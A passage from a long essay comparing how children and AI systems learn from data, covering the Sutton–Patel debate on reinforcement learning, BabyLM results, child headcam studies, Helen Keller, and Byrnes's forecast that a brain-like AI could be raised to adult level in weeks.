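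In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are closer than Sutton allows. A language model guesses the next token and gets a reward based on how well it predicted the real one, so imitation learning is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. This is partly fair, but the two can provide very different amounts of information. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, seeing the right one can provide up to about 17 bits. A pass or fail at the end of a long task provides at most one bit, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens. Turing made much the same point with his example of a child who had to learn a poem from blows.

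AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because it had a simulator. Its search gave the network detailed feedback on every move, in addition to the single bit of information from winning or losing the game. Without similar feedback, a beginner may never succeed often enough to learn anything. A program choosing at random from 50 symbols would produce a particular line of 20 symbols about once in 10<sup>34</sup> attempts, so it would be hopeless to start learning advanced mathematics that way.

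Patel therefore thinks human data gives a machine a useful start even if it matters less later. Language models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, but Patel argues that nobody could have trained them to do it from scratch, because they first had to learn enough from people to get some answers right.

The AI systems that proved open mathematical theorems in 2026 had the same advantage. They learned from human text, and so absorbed a great deal of human culture, before they learned by trial and error. Their success shows how far a machine can go beyond what people taught it, but not what it would achieve without that teaching. A closer parallel to AlphaGo Zero would be a program that started with only axioms and a proof checker and worked out for itself which theorems were worth proving.

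### Oak Lab

Sutton is now trying to build this kind of learner. In July 2026 he left Keen, programmer John Carmack's AI company (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to make agents that keep learning from their own experience. The lab hopes one day to run such an agent on 20 watts, about the power a brain uses (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

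Javed and Sutton are aiming for a network with a trillion weights. Javed admits that running one on 20 watts is impossible today, since just keeping the weights in memory would probably take more power than that. But if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years. Sutton concludes that a design needing 2,000 watts now would need only 20 by then. This depends on the doubling continuing and on someone finding the right algorithm.

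One obstacle is that a network learning from one new example at a time tends to forget what it knew before. Sutton and Javed want to give every weight its own learning speed, so that most change very slowly and old knowledge survives. They also want to keep adding new units with random weights, because a network seems to lose its initial variety as it learns. Sutton calls the forgetting "totally curable", but according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he said at a conference that nobody could yet build his full design, and that human-level AI might be five, ten or even twenty years away.

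Sutton's reasons for wanting machines that never stop learning are also reasons not to generalize from Go. He and Javed believe the world is vastly more complicated than any mind or simulator, partly because it contains so many other minds. However good its initial training, a machine would have to keep learning about the particular people and places it dealt with. Sutton also points out that Go programs and mathematical provers can plan well because people already know exactly what each move or logical step does. In most of life, a machine would first have to learn what its actions do.

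Oak Lab's founders expect culture to play a part in their agents' learning. Javed told Sequoia Capital that agents would encounter human culture as part of their experience and should learn from it. The founders reject relying on people to choose the training examples and then stopping the learning when the product goes on sale.

金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, reports that Sutton is involved in a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, where robots sturdy enough to survive their own mistakes are meant to experiment for months at a time. Sutton compares this to the years toddlers spend learning to walk and grasp things. He told Patel that he expects copying one trained machine into the next to matter much more than learning from people.

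## Language models trained on as many words as a child hears

Language models start by imitating human writing, but they need far more of it than any child gets. By Patel's estimate, a person takes in about 210 million words between birth and adulthood, and leading models train on roughly 50,000 times as many or more. At the human rate, it would take about 860,000 years to reach 10 trillion words.

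Children can talk long before they have heard 210 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) says that a child can acquire language from less than 100 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research suggesting that five-year-olds, who have heard about 50 million, already handle grammar much as adults do. If a model learns as much as a child from the same number of words, developers may be using the trillions of extra words mainly to cover more subjects. If it learns much less, either its learning algorithm is worse than the child's or the child is getting something besides words.

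### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023 researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to build the best language model from a limited amount of text. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million words and the Strict track 100 million. Entrants can choose their own text, but the organisers also supply some. The organisers' 100 million words include about 28 million from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified English Wikipedia (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

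A model usually reads its training text several times. Since 2025 the rules have also limited the total words it reads, counting repeats, to 100 million in the small track and a billion in the larger one. A thousand-word article read ten times therefore counts as a thousand words towards the limit on the size of the training text and ten thousand towards the limit on total words read, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains. Children hear most sentences only once, though they may go back over some of them in memory.

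The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Individual people score close to 90 per cent. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million.

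GPT-BERT won the challenge in 2024 by learning both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. But a third of its text came from Cosmopedia, which a much larger language model had written. That model had learned from far more than 100 million words, and its training was a hidden input to GPT-BERT.

The 2025 contest gave separate prizes for language tasks and for matching human behaviour, such as difficulty with the same words. On the language tasks, the Strict-Small winner was trained most on the words it predicted least well. The Strict winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts missing. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that two new models beat the older ones in the Strict-Small track, with overall averages of 42.3 against 37.4. In the Strict track, no new model beat GPT-BERT,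 which averaged 43.5.

The 2026 results are similar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score in the Strict track was about 81 per cent in early May. GPT-BERT scored higher, at 86 per cent, perhaps partly because models in 2024 could train on the same text any number of times. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that led the Strict track on a test of everyday knowledge with only 59.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

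### What the small models can't do

A child who knows the sentence "the boy who is smiling is tall" can turn it into "is the boy who is smiling tall?" A learner that moved the first "is" to the front would say "is the boy who smiling is tall?", a mistake that children seldom make. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on fewer than 100 million words did little better than chance on such questions. More text didn't help much, since one group of models failed about as often with 50 million words as with 10 million.

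The models also have trouble keeping track of objects as they move. In one test, the model reads a passage about people moving objects between boxes, then picks the contents of one box from five options. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports scores of 19 per cent for a standard model in the small track and 16 per cent for its own model. Guessing would score 20 per cent.

A more important weakness is that these models can't learn well from examples in a prompt. A large language model can often use a new notation after seeing it once, without any change to its weights. Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace some of their tests with ones that used this ability, but gave up because the small models lacked it. They cite research in which the internal mechanism for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 12 to 24 times as many words as Patel estimates for a whole childhood. If large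 models learn quickly only after that much training, their quick learning doesn't show that the algorithm itself needs little data.

The challenge has also tested a few things that resemble upbringing. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same grammar score as models trained on the same amount of ordinary Wikipedia text. Putting easy text before hard text didn't consistently help. In 2025, some entrants could use a larger model as a teacher. The winning student model wrote endings for stories, and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. None of the models with a teacher did better than the best models trained without one. Pictures didn't help either, though only one team entered a model that used them that year.

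These results could mean that a child's efficiency depends little on how people speak to it or teach it, or that current algorithms can't use such help. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may respond to something language models can't detect, such as whether the speaker is the person who looks after them. For example, a transcript of a mother naming a dog leaves out the dog, her pointing finger and the child's interest in both.

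### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored some of what a transcript leaves out by using video from a camera that one boy wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of footage provided 600,000 images and 37,500 utterances, but covered only about 1 per cent of his waking hours in that period.

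The model had one neural network for images and another for words. Each network turned its input into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike when an image and an utterance had occurred together, and less alike when they hadn't. The training included no definitions of the words and no list of objects to look for.

The researchers then gave the model a word such as "ball" and four images from the boy's surroundings. It chose the right image 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 per cent. When the researchers trained their own model on the same footage but paired the utterances with the wrong images, it scored only 26.7 per cent. So the model depended on people talking about things while the child could see them, which parents do throughout the day without thinking of it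 as teaching.

The model did much worse with unfamiliar pictures of single objects on a white background, scoring 34.7 per cent to CLIP's 99.4. A child of about two understands around 300 words and can recognise a spoon in someone else's kitchen. But that child has had roughly a hundred times as much experience as the recordings contained and can also handle objects, so the result can't show whether the child's algorithm is better. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that current models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to make meaningful generalizations. That is fair for the boy's everyday words, but the experiment didn't test anything as complicated as grammar or reasoning.

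Later studies have used more footage and more realistic training. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) describes how automatic transcription increased the available data sevenfold and let researchers train separate models on recordings from three children. The models learned words from each child's data.

The original model went through its footage hundreds of times in shuffled order. Norman, Lake and Ren (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained a model on a single pass through the recordings in the order they happened. The model stored some earlier moments and trained on them again, a little as a person might remember them. It came much closer than other single-pass methods to matching a model that could go back over everything.

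Generalising to new places remains difficult. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on video from these children did very poorly on footage that 923 other people had filmed at 74 sites. The children had lived in only four homes between them, so the new scenes were full of objects the model had never seen. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a larger collection, BabyView, with more than 800 hours of video from 31 children. It should help researchers find out how much of the problem comes from narrow surroundings, though a real child also grows up in only a few homes.

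### A teenager's first driving lesson

In June 2026, a post on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI, argued that most of the gap between people and machines disappears in a fair comparison. A teenager may learn to drive in about thirty hours, but has already spent years learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and what a red light means. Developers often train a model broadly first, which is called pretraining, and then give it brief specialised training, called fine-tuning. The post says people "are fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run".

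A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much such knowledge can matter. They asked people to play a simple video game and then disguised its ladders, keys and monsters so that players couldn't recognise them. People finished the normal game in less than two minutes but took more than twenty to finish the most heavily disguised version. Many said they resorted to memorising which moves worked. Even then they knew a lot that an untrained neural network doesn't, including how to steer a character around a screen.

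The post adds that self-driving cars have unusually small networks. Tesla's current onboard computer can hold at most about 32 billion weights, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. Small networks need more data, so car makers have to compensate with billions of miles of driving.

It also points to EfficientZero V2, a program that learned to beat the average human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play per game. The program builds its own model of each game and practises inside it, so it learns more from each minute of real play. Despite this average, it did very badly on some games. In *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100 points while people scored nearly 70,000.

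Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* has a good answer to the argument that people learn new skills quickly because of what they learned earlier. Patel notes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. But AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. These models have already been trained on more text than any person could read, so a lack of background knowledge can't be why they need so much more instruction and practice.

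The post replies that a model can pick up an unfamiliar programming tool from its documentation in a single session. Both observations are accurate. A large model can learn quickly from the text it is given, but it loses that learning when the session ends unless someone trains it further. A new employee remembers what they learn each day and builds on it, but getting a language model to do the same still takes a great deal of data.

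Byrnes agreed in the comments that comparing thirty hours of practice with a car maker's entire data set is unfair, and said he had never relied on it. He argued that the brain would still do better if the experience were equal. He said no known general learning algorithm would become a competent driver after the equivalent of eighteen years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by thirty hours of driving practice. If one existed, he thought, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

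The post's author conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are missing. But the author gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few standard improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means driving day and night, it is nearly 600 times as much practice as a teenager gets. The author also doubted that such a system would fit in a car, which would explain why no company has built one.

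Nobody has tried the experiment with a network close to the brain's size, so the lack of success isn't conclusive. BabyLM is a small version of it. Its models get as many words as a child hears, but not the child's senses or years of activity, and they fall short of children. The writer Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites BabyLM and the child-video work as signs that neural networks learn about as well as people from small amounts of data. That reading is too generous, because the small models do badly at forming questions and keeping track of objects.

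The teenage driver example supports the hidden-input objection because it shows that a short course of training can depend on a long upbringing. But calling childhood "pretraining" doesn't explain why childhood works so well. A teenager has heard about 200 million words by the first driving lesson, while a language model needs many times as many before it can learn from a prompt. The post's main explanation is that the teenager has also received an enormous amount of data through the senses.

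### Blind, deaf and deafblind learners

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has already taken in over a thousand terabytes through the eyes, more than fifty times as much as a text collection of 10 trillion tokens. The LessWrong post corrects this, because each fibre in the optic nerve seems to carry about 10 bits a second instead of LeCun's 80, and the two eyes see much the same thing. For a twelve-year-old, the revised figure is

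12 million bits a second × 200 million waking seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits

or about 300 terabytes. The largest openly documented text collections hold about 40 trillion tokens, which take up some 80 terabytes. So by this count the child has had about four times as much data as the model, or fifteen times as much if we allow for how predictable text is.

Gwern objects that the raw rate means little, because most of what we see is also predictable. Someone looking at a wall for an hour receives billions of bits but learns almost nothing. The post acknowledges that it doesn't fully account for this.

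Blind people, who are as intelligent as anyone else, provide a more direct test. Byrnes recalls that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data, though he hadn't checked this and says the calculation is controversial. If he is right, a blind twelve-year-old has received less than 3 terabytes, a small fraction of what a leading language model has. But the post's guess is that the other senses together supply about as much as vision, which would still give a blind child hundreds of terabytes. Blind people show that sight isn't necessary for intelligence, but they may still get plenty of data through their other senses.

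People who are both blind and deaf are a harder test. The best-known is Helen Keller, whom Turing used as an example. An illness left her blind and deaf at nineteen months. Over the next five years, living with her family, she invented several dozen signs to ask for things. In March 1887, when she was six, Anne Sullivan began teaching her by spelling words into her palm. About a month later, Keller felt water from a pump running over one hand while Sullivan spelled "water" into the other, and understood that the movements were a name. She learned hundreds of words within months. In 1904 she graduated from Radcliffe College, where Sullivan had spelled the lectures into her hand.

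We can only guess how much language reached Keller. If she took in 10,000 words a day from Sullivan's hand and from books in raised type, the total over those seventeen years would be about 62 million. This is less than the BabyLM limit of 100 million, and it was enough for a university degree. Keller still had touch, smell and the feeling of her own movements. She had also seen and heard normally for more than a year and a half, which may have helped a lot. She was exceptional, and people who are deafblind from birth often have other disabilities with the same cause, so she is not a typical case.

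Even with these reservations, Keller's abilities are very hard to explain by the quantity of data she received. Her case supports Byrnes's view that the brain does something with limited data that current algorithms don't. It also supports his critics, because nearly everything she knew about history, literature and mathematics came to her through language. Before Sullivan arrived, Keller had the same brain, a prosperous family and people who cared for her, but like the home signers in Nicaragua, she had little access to what those people knew.

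Sullivan's method also differed from the way a model is trained on text. She soon gave up formal lessons and spelled whole sentences about whatever Keller was doing, as people talk to babies who can't yet answer. Keller could ask for the name of anything she touched, and Sullivan could correct her. Spelling was slow, but Keller got most of the words when she had a use for them.

### A text corpus as culture

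Language models get their culture in a very different way. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large AI models are best understood as *cultural technologies*, tools for passing on and reorganising what other people know. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, compares them to writing, print, libraries and internet search, and says she thinks it is a mistake to see them as new minds. She says a kitten is an intelligent agent but won't change the world much, whereas print did.

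On this view, a language model doesn't need a childhood because it learns by finding patterns in the reports of people who have already found out how things work. Gopnik's research suggests that children instead find this out by experimenting. She describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and an avocado, in which he bangs the avocado, picks it up and turns it over instead of eating it.

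The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that newer models reason, prove theorems and make small discoveries that were not on the internet before. Gopnik replied that text also contains patterns of reasoning, which a model can reproduce in a new setting. She would be impressed if a model designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. They spoke in October 2025. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 support Cowen's objection, since no summary of what people had written could have contained them. The idea of a cultural technology still describes the models' origins well, but no longer covers everything they can do.

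Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that in AI, general methods that use a lot of computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people see language models as an example. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) argues that these models also depend on human knowledge, but get it from text instead of from the programmer. It quotes Sutton's remark that they are "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Go programs could generate all the games they needed, but a language model can't generate true facts about people or their languages by itself. It can produce more example summaries, but the facts in them have to come from another source.

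With present algorithms, then, the most capable AI systems do depend on culture, but developers could copy most of it from the internet.

A large text corpus provides some of what a child gets from an upbringing. It contains textbooks, worked examples, arguments and their rebuttals, and millions of exchanges in which one person answers another's question. A model that learns to predict this text learns ways of explaining things as well as facts. The corpus also presents the same idea in many versions, much as a child hears the same warning from a parent, a teacher and a friend.

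But a corpus can't respond to the learner. A child who says "goed" may hear "yes, we went" a moment later, and one who is confused can ask. During pretraining, a model gets the next passage whether or not it learned from the last one, and it gets no evidence of what would have happened if it had produced something else. Later training adds some feedback when experts mark the model's answers or a program checks its solutions. A commenter on the LessWrong post expects training to move further in this direction, because people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes.

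The corpus also comes from people who had an upbringing, and most of it is written for readers who had one too. Someone writing a bread recipe tells the reader to knead until the dough is smooth, assuming they know what smooth dough feels like. Much of what parents teach small children rarely appears in writing because everyone who can read already knows it. A model may learn some of this knowledge from traces in trillions of words, which could be one reason models need so many.

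A brain-like AI that learned as efficiently as Keller would need only a tiny part of that text. The words of an ordinary childhood would fill little more than a gigabyte. The hard part would be deciding which text to give the AI and when. Sullivan made those decisions for Keller by watching what she reached for.

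## The proposal to train a brain-like AI to adulthood in weeks

Helen Keller's education took years, but in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that a brain-like AI would go from random weights to adult human level in maybe a couple of weeks. If he is right, such an AI may still need an upbringing, but providing one would hardly slow its builders down.

Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run such an AI. Once the AI did anything impressive, he expects it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to turn it into a *superintelligence*, which figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast about language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly in no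 time at all if a single training run produces a superintelligence. In 2025, he guessed that it would take 5 to 25 years for someone to find the algorithm.

### Why Byrnes expects a short climb

Byrnes believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core. A language model becomes useful early because it copies what people wrote, but a brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which learned chess as well as Go. Most of the work was getting it to the level of a skilled player, and making it far better than any human took little more. He thinks general ability would develop the same way, because anything that could stop a brain-like AI from surpassing people would also have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work.

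Once the AI reached the human range of intelligence, its developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster or make it more curious than most people. If they got stuck, they could search about 100,000 neuroscience papers for brain mechanisms they hadn't yet copied.

A commenter objected that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself, so the brain's algorithm might combine something like 20 innovations. Developers who found only some of them might have an AI that was incredibly expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years. Byrnes replied that weaker versions would exist, but that nobody would be impressed by an AI that did less than a language model. On this account, the jump is sudden partly because few people are paying attention beforehand.

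Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also expects a slower path. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human, which is a lot if the first version already fills a data centre. He gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent, takes an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. Neither he nor Byrnes has much evidence beyond the history of other kinds of AI.

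### How much hardware it would take

Byrnes guesses that training would take a thousandth of the computing that the largest language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, so a brain-like AI would need about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> a second. Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten such chips, which at full speed would need

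2 × 10<sup>22</sup> ÷ 10<sup>16</sup> = 2 million seconds

or 23 days. That is close to his couple of weeks. With only one gaming card, he says, training might take many months.

Another commenter roughly estimated that a brain does 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime, 15 times as many. The ten chips would need more than eleven months to do that many, and finishing in two weeks would take about 250 chips. But the commenter estimated that this much computing cost only about $200,000 in 2025, so even if Byrnes's estimate is much too low, many companies and universities could afford it.

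Memory is a bigger problem for the gaming card. If an AI needs a one-byte weight for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the weights alone take up 100 terabytes. A top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes, so storing them would take more than 3,000 cards. The commenter who raised this objection also tried more favorable assumptions, with only a trillion weights of two bits each, and still got 250 gigabytes. One card is enough only if a brain-like AI needs far fewer weights than the brain has synapses.

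*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the 2026 LessWrong post that compared childhood to pretraining, argues that most ways of making machines learn from less data would use more computing than today's largest models. Byrnes answered that his low figure comes mainly from his views about how much computation the brain does, and only slightly from how little data it needs. Those views could be right, but there is no working model of the cortex to check them against. If they are wrong, training could still take two weeks on a large cluster, but far fewer groups would have one.

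### What later results did to his view of language models

Some of what Byrnes wrote about language models in 2025 is out of date. He said that learning to imitate human text quickly gives them powerful abilities, but with "a natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge. He also expected them to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and never to work as researchers themselves.

In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison 2026). Language models later produced new results on much better-known problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Byrnes was therefore wrong to treat existing human knowledge as a limit on what language models can do.

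Byrnes updated his view during 2026. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he argues that reinforcement learning adds a small but very useful amount to what these models learn from human text. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time will solve it once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, which is effectively never. If reinforcement learning raises the figure to 95 per cent, the model succeeds about 36 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). Byrnes wouldn't call that a new way of solving problems, since the model could already take every step. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it also shows why imitation need not limit a model to what people already know, because 20 familiar steps can lead to a theorem that nobody had proved.

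Byrnes makes a similar point about the new mathematics. A mathematician with the right background can follow the machine's proof quickly, using concepts that people had already developed. AlphaZero, by contrast, worked out a body of knowledge about Go for itself. Byrnes still holds that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever", and the 2026 proofs don't settle whether he is right. He doubts, for instance, that a language model will ever found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

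Language models are getting better at sticking with long tasks, though. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps and several months of play. In June a newer model, Fable, finished the similar *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, close to the time a typical ten-year-old takes. The internet is full of guides to these games, so finishing them is better evidence of persistence than of an ability to discover things.

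In July 2026 Byrnes also added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* arguing that a brain-like AI wouldn't need most of the many small improvements that have made language models more efficient. He says those gains came largely from the way language models depend on huge amounts of data and computing. He was replying to the many people who infer from these improvements that any new kind of AI would need a similar series.

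In 2025 Byrnes imagined superintelligence arriving in a world much like the one he was writing in. Language models have since improved, and a brain-like AI would now have to outdo programs that solve open problems in mathematics before anyone found it impressive. It could therefore stay obscure for longer, as he predicts, but the jump when it overtook them would be smaller.

### The right algorithm in an empty room

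Byrnes had written that if today's theories of the cortex were correct and complete, simulations based on them could do everything the cortex does, including inventing new sciences. Because the simulations can't, Byrnes concluded that the theories must be wrong or incomplete. A critic in the comments said this didn't follow. In the critic's view, a human brain is useless without roughly 5 to 15 years of training, in which at least one adult works hard to help it reach the right stages at the right times. Nobody has given the simulations anything similar, and the critic argued that even a perfect copy of the brain's algorithm would do nothing interesting in an empty room.

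Byrnes replied that the existing models are so crude that no upbringing could help them, and that a good enough training environment would be much easier to provide than the critic thought. Some people who are clever, energetic and eager to get things done teach themselves mathematics or engineering to an expert level without being forced to study. They use a library or an internet connection, and may write to an expert if they get stuck.

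The critic agreed about school but pointed out that these people had still learned to speak and do much else by imitating adults, and had lived among books and tools made by others. The critic knew of several brilliant people with little schooling but "no brilliant people who were feral children".

Byrnes found this nitpicky but changed the sentence. It now says that people *could* turn a complete theory into simulations with the cortex's abilities, which leaves room for failures caused by bad code, slow hardware or a poor environment. The minimum he thought would be enough for the young AI was some of the simulated worlds that researchers already use, where it could move around and stack blocks, and free two-way access to the internet, "especially YouTube". He was talking only about making the AI capable, not safe.

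The critic is right that a simulation's failure to do science doesn't prove its algorithm is wrong, since a newborn has the right algorithm and can't do any science either. The remark about feral children is weaker, because isolation was never the only thing that harmed them. Byrnes's examples of self-taught experts show that people can become experts without lessons after a childhood spent among other people, but they don't show what a learner would do without that childhood.

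Byrnes and the critic mostly agree about whether a brain-like AI would need culture. The internet contains an enormous amount of it, and an AI with two-way access could also get answers from people. Byrnes thinks a group of such AIs could invent a language from nothing, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, while the critic replies that human language probably took centuries or millennia to develop. Builders wouldn't need to settle this, since the AIs could learn English, so the practical disagreement is about whether blocks and YouTube are enough.

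### What the internet can replace

An internet connection can provide more of an upbringing than text alone, because it includes recorded lectures and videos of people cooking, welding and arguing. A learner can also write a program, run it and see at once whether it works. Unlike a child, a machine can watch a recording as fast as its hardware allows.

Nearly all of this assumes that the learner already understands language. Until it does, the AI would be in roughly the position of Nicaragua's home signers. It would first have to learn to talk, and recordings may be a poor way to do that if it learns as infants do. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues reported that American nine-month-olds learned to tell two Mandarin speech sounds apart after a dozen play sessions with a Mandarin speaker. Infants who got the same sessions on a screen showed no sign of learning the difference.

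This matters for Byrnes's proposal because he says that a brain-like AI would respond "huh?" to a remark it didn't understand, rather than just learning to repeat it as a language model does. A learner like that would get much more from a good explanation, but only if somebody was there to give one, since a video doesn't stop to explain when the learner is confused.

Language models could answer many of the learner's questions. They can already explain a point in several ways, set exercises and correct the answers at any hour. Their own training on trillions of words would be a hidden input too, but developers have already paid for it. Nobody has tested whether a language model could bring up a machine that can't yet talk, because nobody has had an infant machine with the brain's learning algorithm.

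### How much of childhood has to happen in real time

In a footnote, Byrnes assumes a "100+-fold speedup" over human childhood. It would come from running the AI faster than a brain, having it gather experience in parallel, and cutting out time that people waste. A speedup of exactly 100 would turn 18 years into 66 days. Getting down to two weeks would take a speedup of about 470, nearly five times the minimum he assumes.

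Any figure of this kind assumes that the whole of childhood can go faster. But a machine can't hurry a human teacher or make bread rise sooner. Suppose that a share *s* of 18 years' experience must happen in real time and that the rest runs *k* times faster. The upbringing then takes

18 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) years

Nobody knows the right value of *s* or *k*, so the results below are only an illustration.

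| Share in real time | 100 times faster | 470 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 days | 14 days | 16 hours |
| 1% | 131 days | 80 days | 66 days |
| 10% | 2.0 years | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |

If even one per cent of childhood, about a quarter of an hour a day, has to happen in real time, a two-week upbringing takes nearly three months. If a tenth has to, better hardware hardly helps. Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. As the rest of a job gets faster, the part you can't speed up soon accounts for most of the time.

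Conversation with people is an obvious candidate for the slow part. If an AI running at 470 times human speed emails an expert and gets an answer the next day, it has waited as long, by its own clock, as a person who waits fifteen months. It could study something else in the meantime, but not the thing it was stuck on. A tutor that is also a machine would help a great deal. Suppose that a language model writes 100 words a second, about 40 times as fast as people talk, and that a tenth of childhood is conversation. The total becomes

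18 × (0.1/40 + 0.9/470) years

or 29 days, where human partners would have made it 1.8 years.

Physical practice is slow too, because a dropped cup falls no faster for an AI than for a person. A simulation can run faster than the real world, but it may not accurately reproduce details such as how a cup breaks. The AI might need only a little real-world practice, though. Byrnes points out that a person who wants to control an unfamiliar robot gets much better at it within a few hours. A few hundred hours of such practice would be well under 1 per cent of 18 years.

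Learning from long projects is harder to speed up because the results come slowly. A gardener finds out in July whether the March planting was a mistake, and a manager may not know for a year whether promoting somebody was wise. People learn a lot of judgement this way, mostly as adults. An AI without this experience could reach the level of an able 18-year-old and still be unfit to run a hospital.

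Parallel copies can shorten some of this. If a hundred copies split the real-time tenth of childhood evenly and then pool what they have learned, that part shrinks from 1.8 years to less than a week, and the whole upbringing takes about 19 days. But some experience has to come in order. A hundred copies that each bake a first loaf on the same morning will learn a lot about first loaves, but not what a baker learns from a hundredth loaf after spending the previous 99 correcting mistakes.

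Byrnes's two-week figure depends more on what share of an upbringing must happen at its own pace and in its own order than on fast chips. That share could be close to zero for reading, mathematics and programming, but it could easily be several per cent for dealing with people, unless machines can stand in for the people.

### One upbringing for every copy

A country that wants another thousand surgeons has to raise and train a thousand people, but the owners of a machine that has learned surgery can copy its weights a thousand times in an afternoon. Even if raising the first machine took 18 years and a devoted human family, they would have to do it only once.

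Copies can also go on learning from one another, as the hundred bakers did. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has often contrasted this with the way brains share knowledge. No synapse in one person's brain corresponds exactly to a synapse in another's, so people have to explain things, and a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits. Copies of a neural network start with identical weights. If experience changes the weights *w* by Δ<sub>1</sub> in the first copy, Δ<sub>2</sub> in the second and so on, their owners can give all *n* copies the new weights

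*w* + (Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*

and each then has something of what all the others learned. With a trillion weights, that means exchanging a trillion numbers at once.

Developers already train large models in much this way, with many chips processing different data and combining their changes after every small step. Merging is less certain to work for copies that have learned separately for months. Two such copies may use the same weight for different purposes, so averaging their weights could produce a model worse than either. Their owners could instead record what each copy did and train a single model on all the recordings, which is slower but avoids the problem. Byrnes lists merging among the reasons a brain-like AI could outdo people, but nobody knows how well its copies would merge, because the algorithm doesn't exist yet.

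Copying also makes the cost of the first upbringing almost irrelevant. A company might balk at paying 20 full-time carers and teachers for two years to raise one adult, but it would see the expense differently if it could then make as many copies of that adult as its chips could run.

### Skills nobody wrote down

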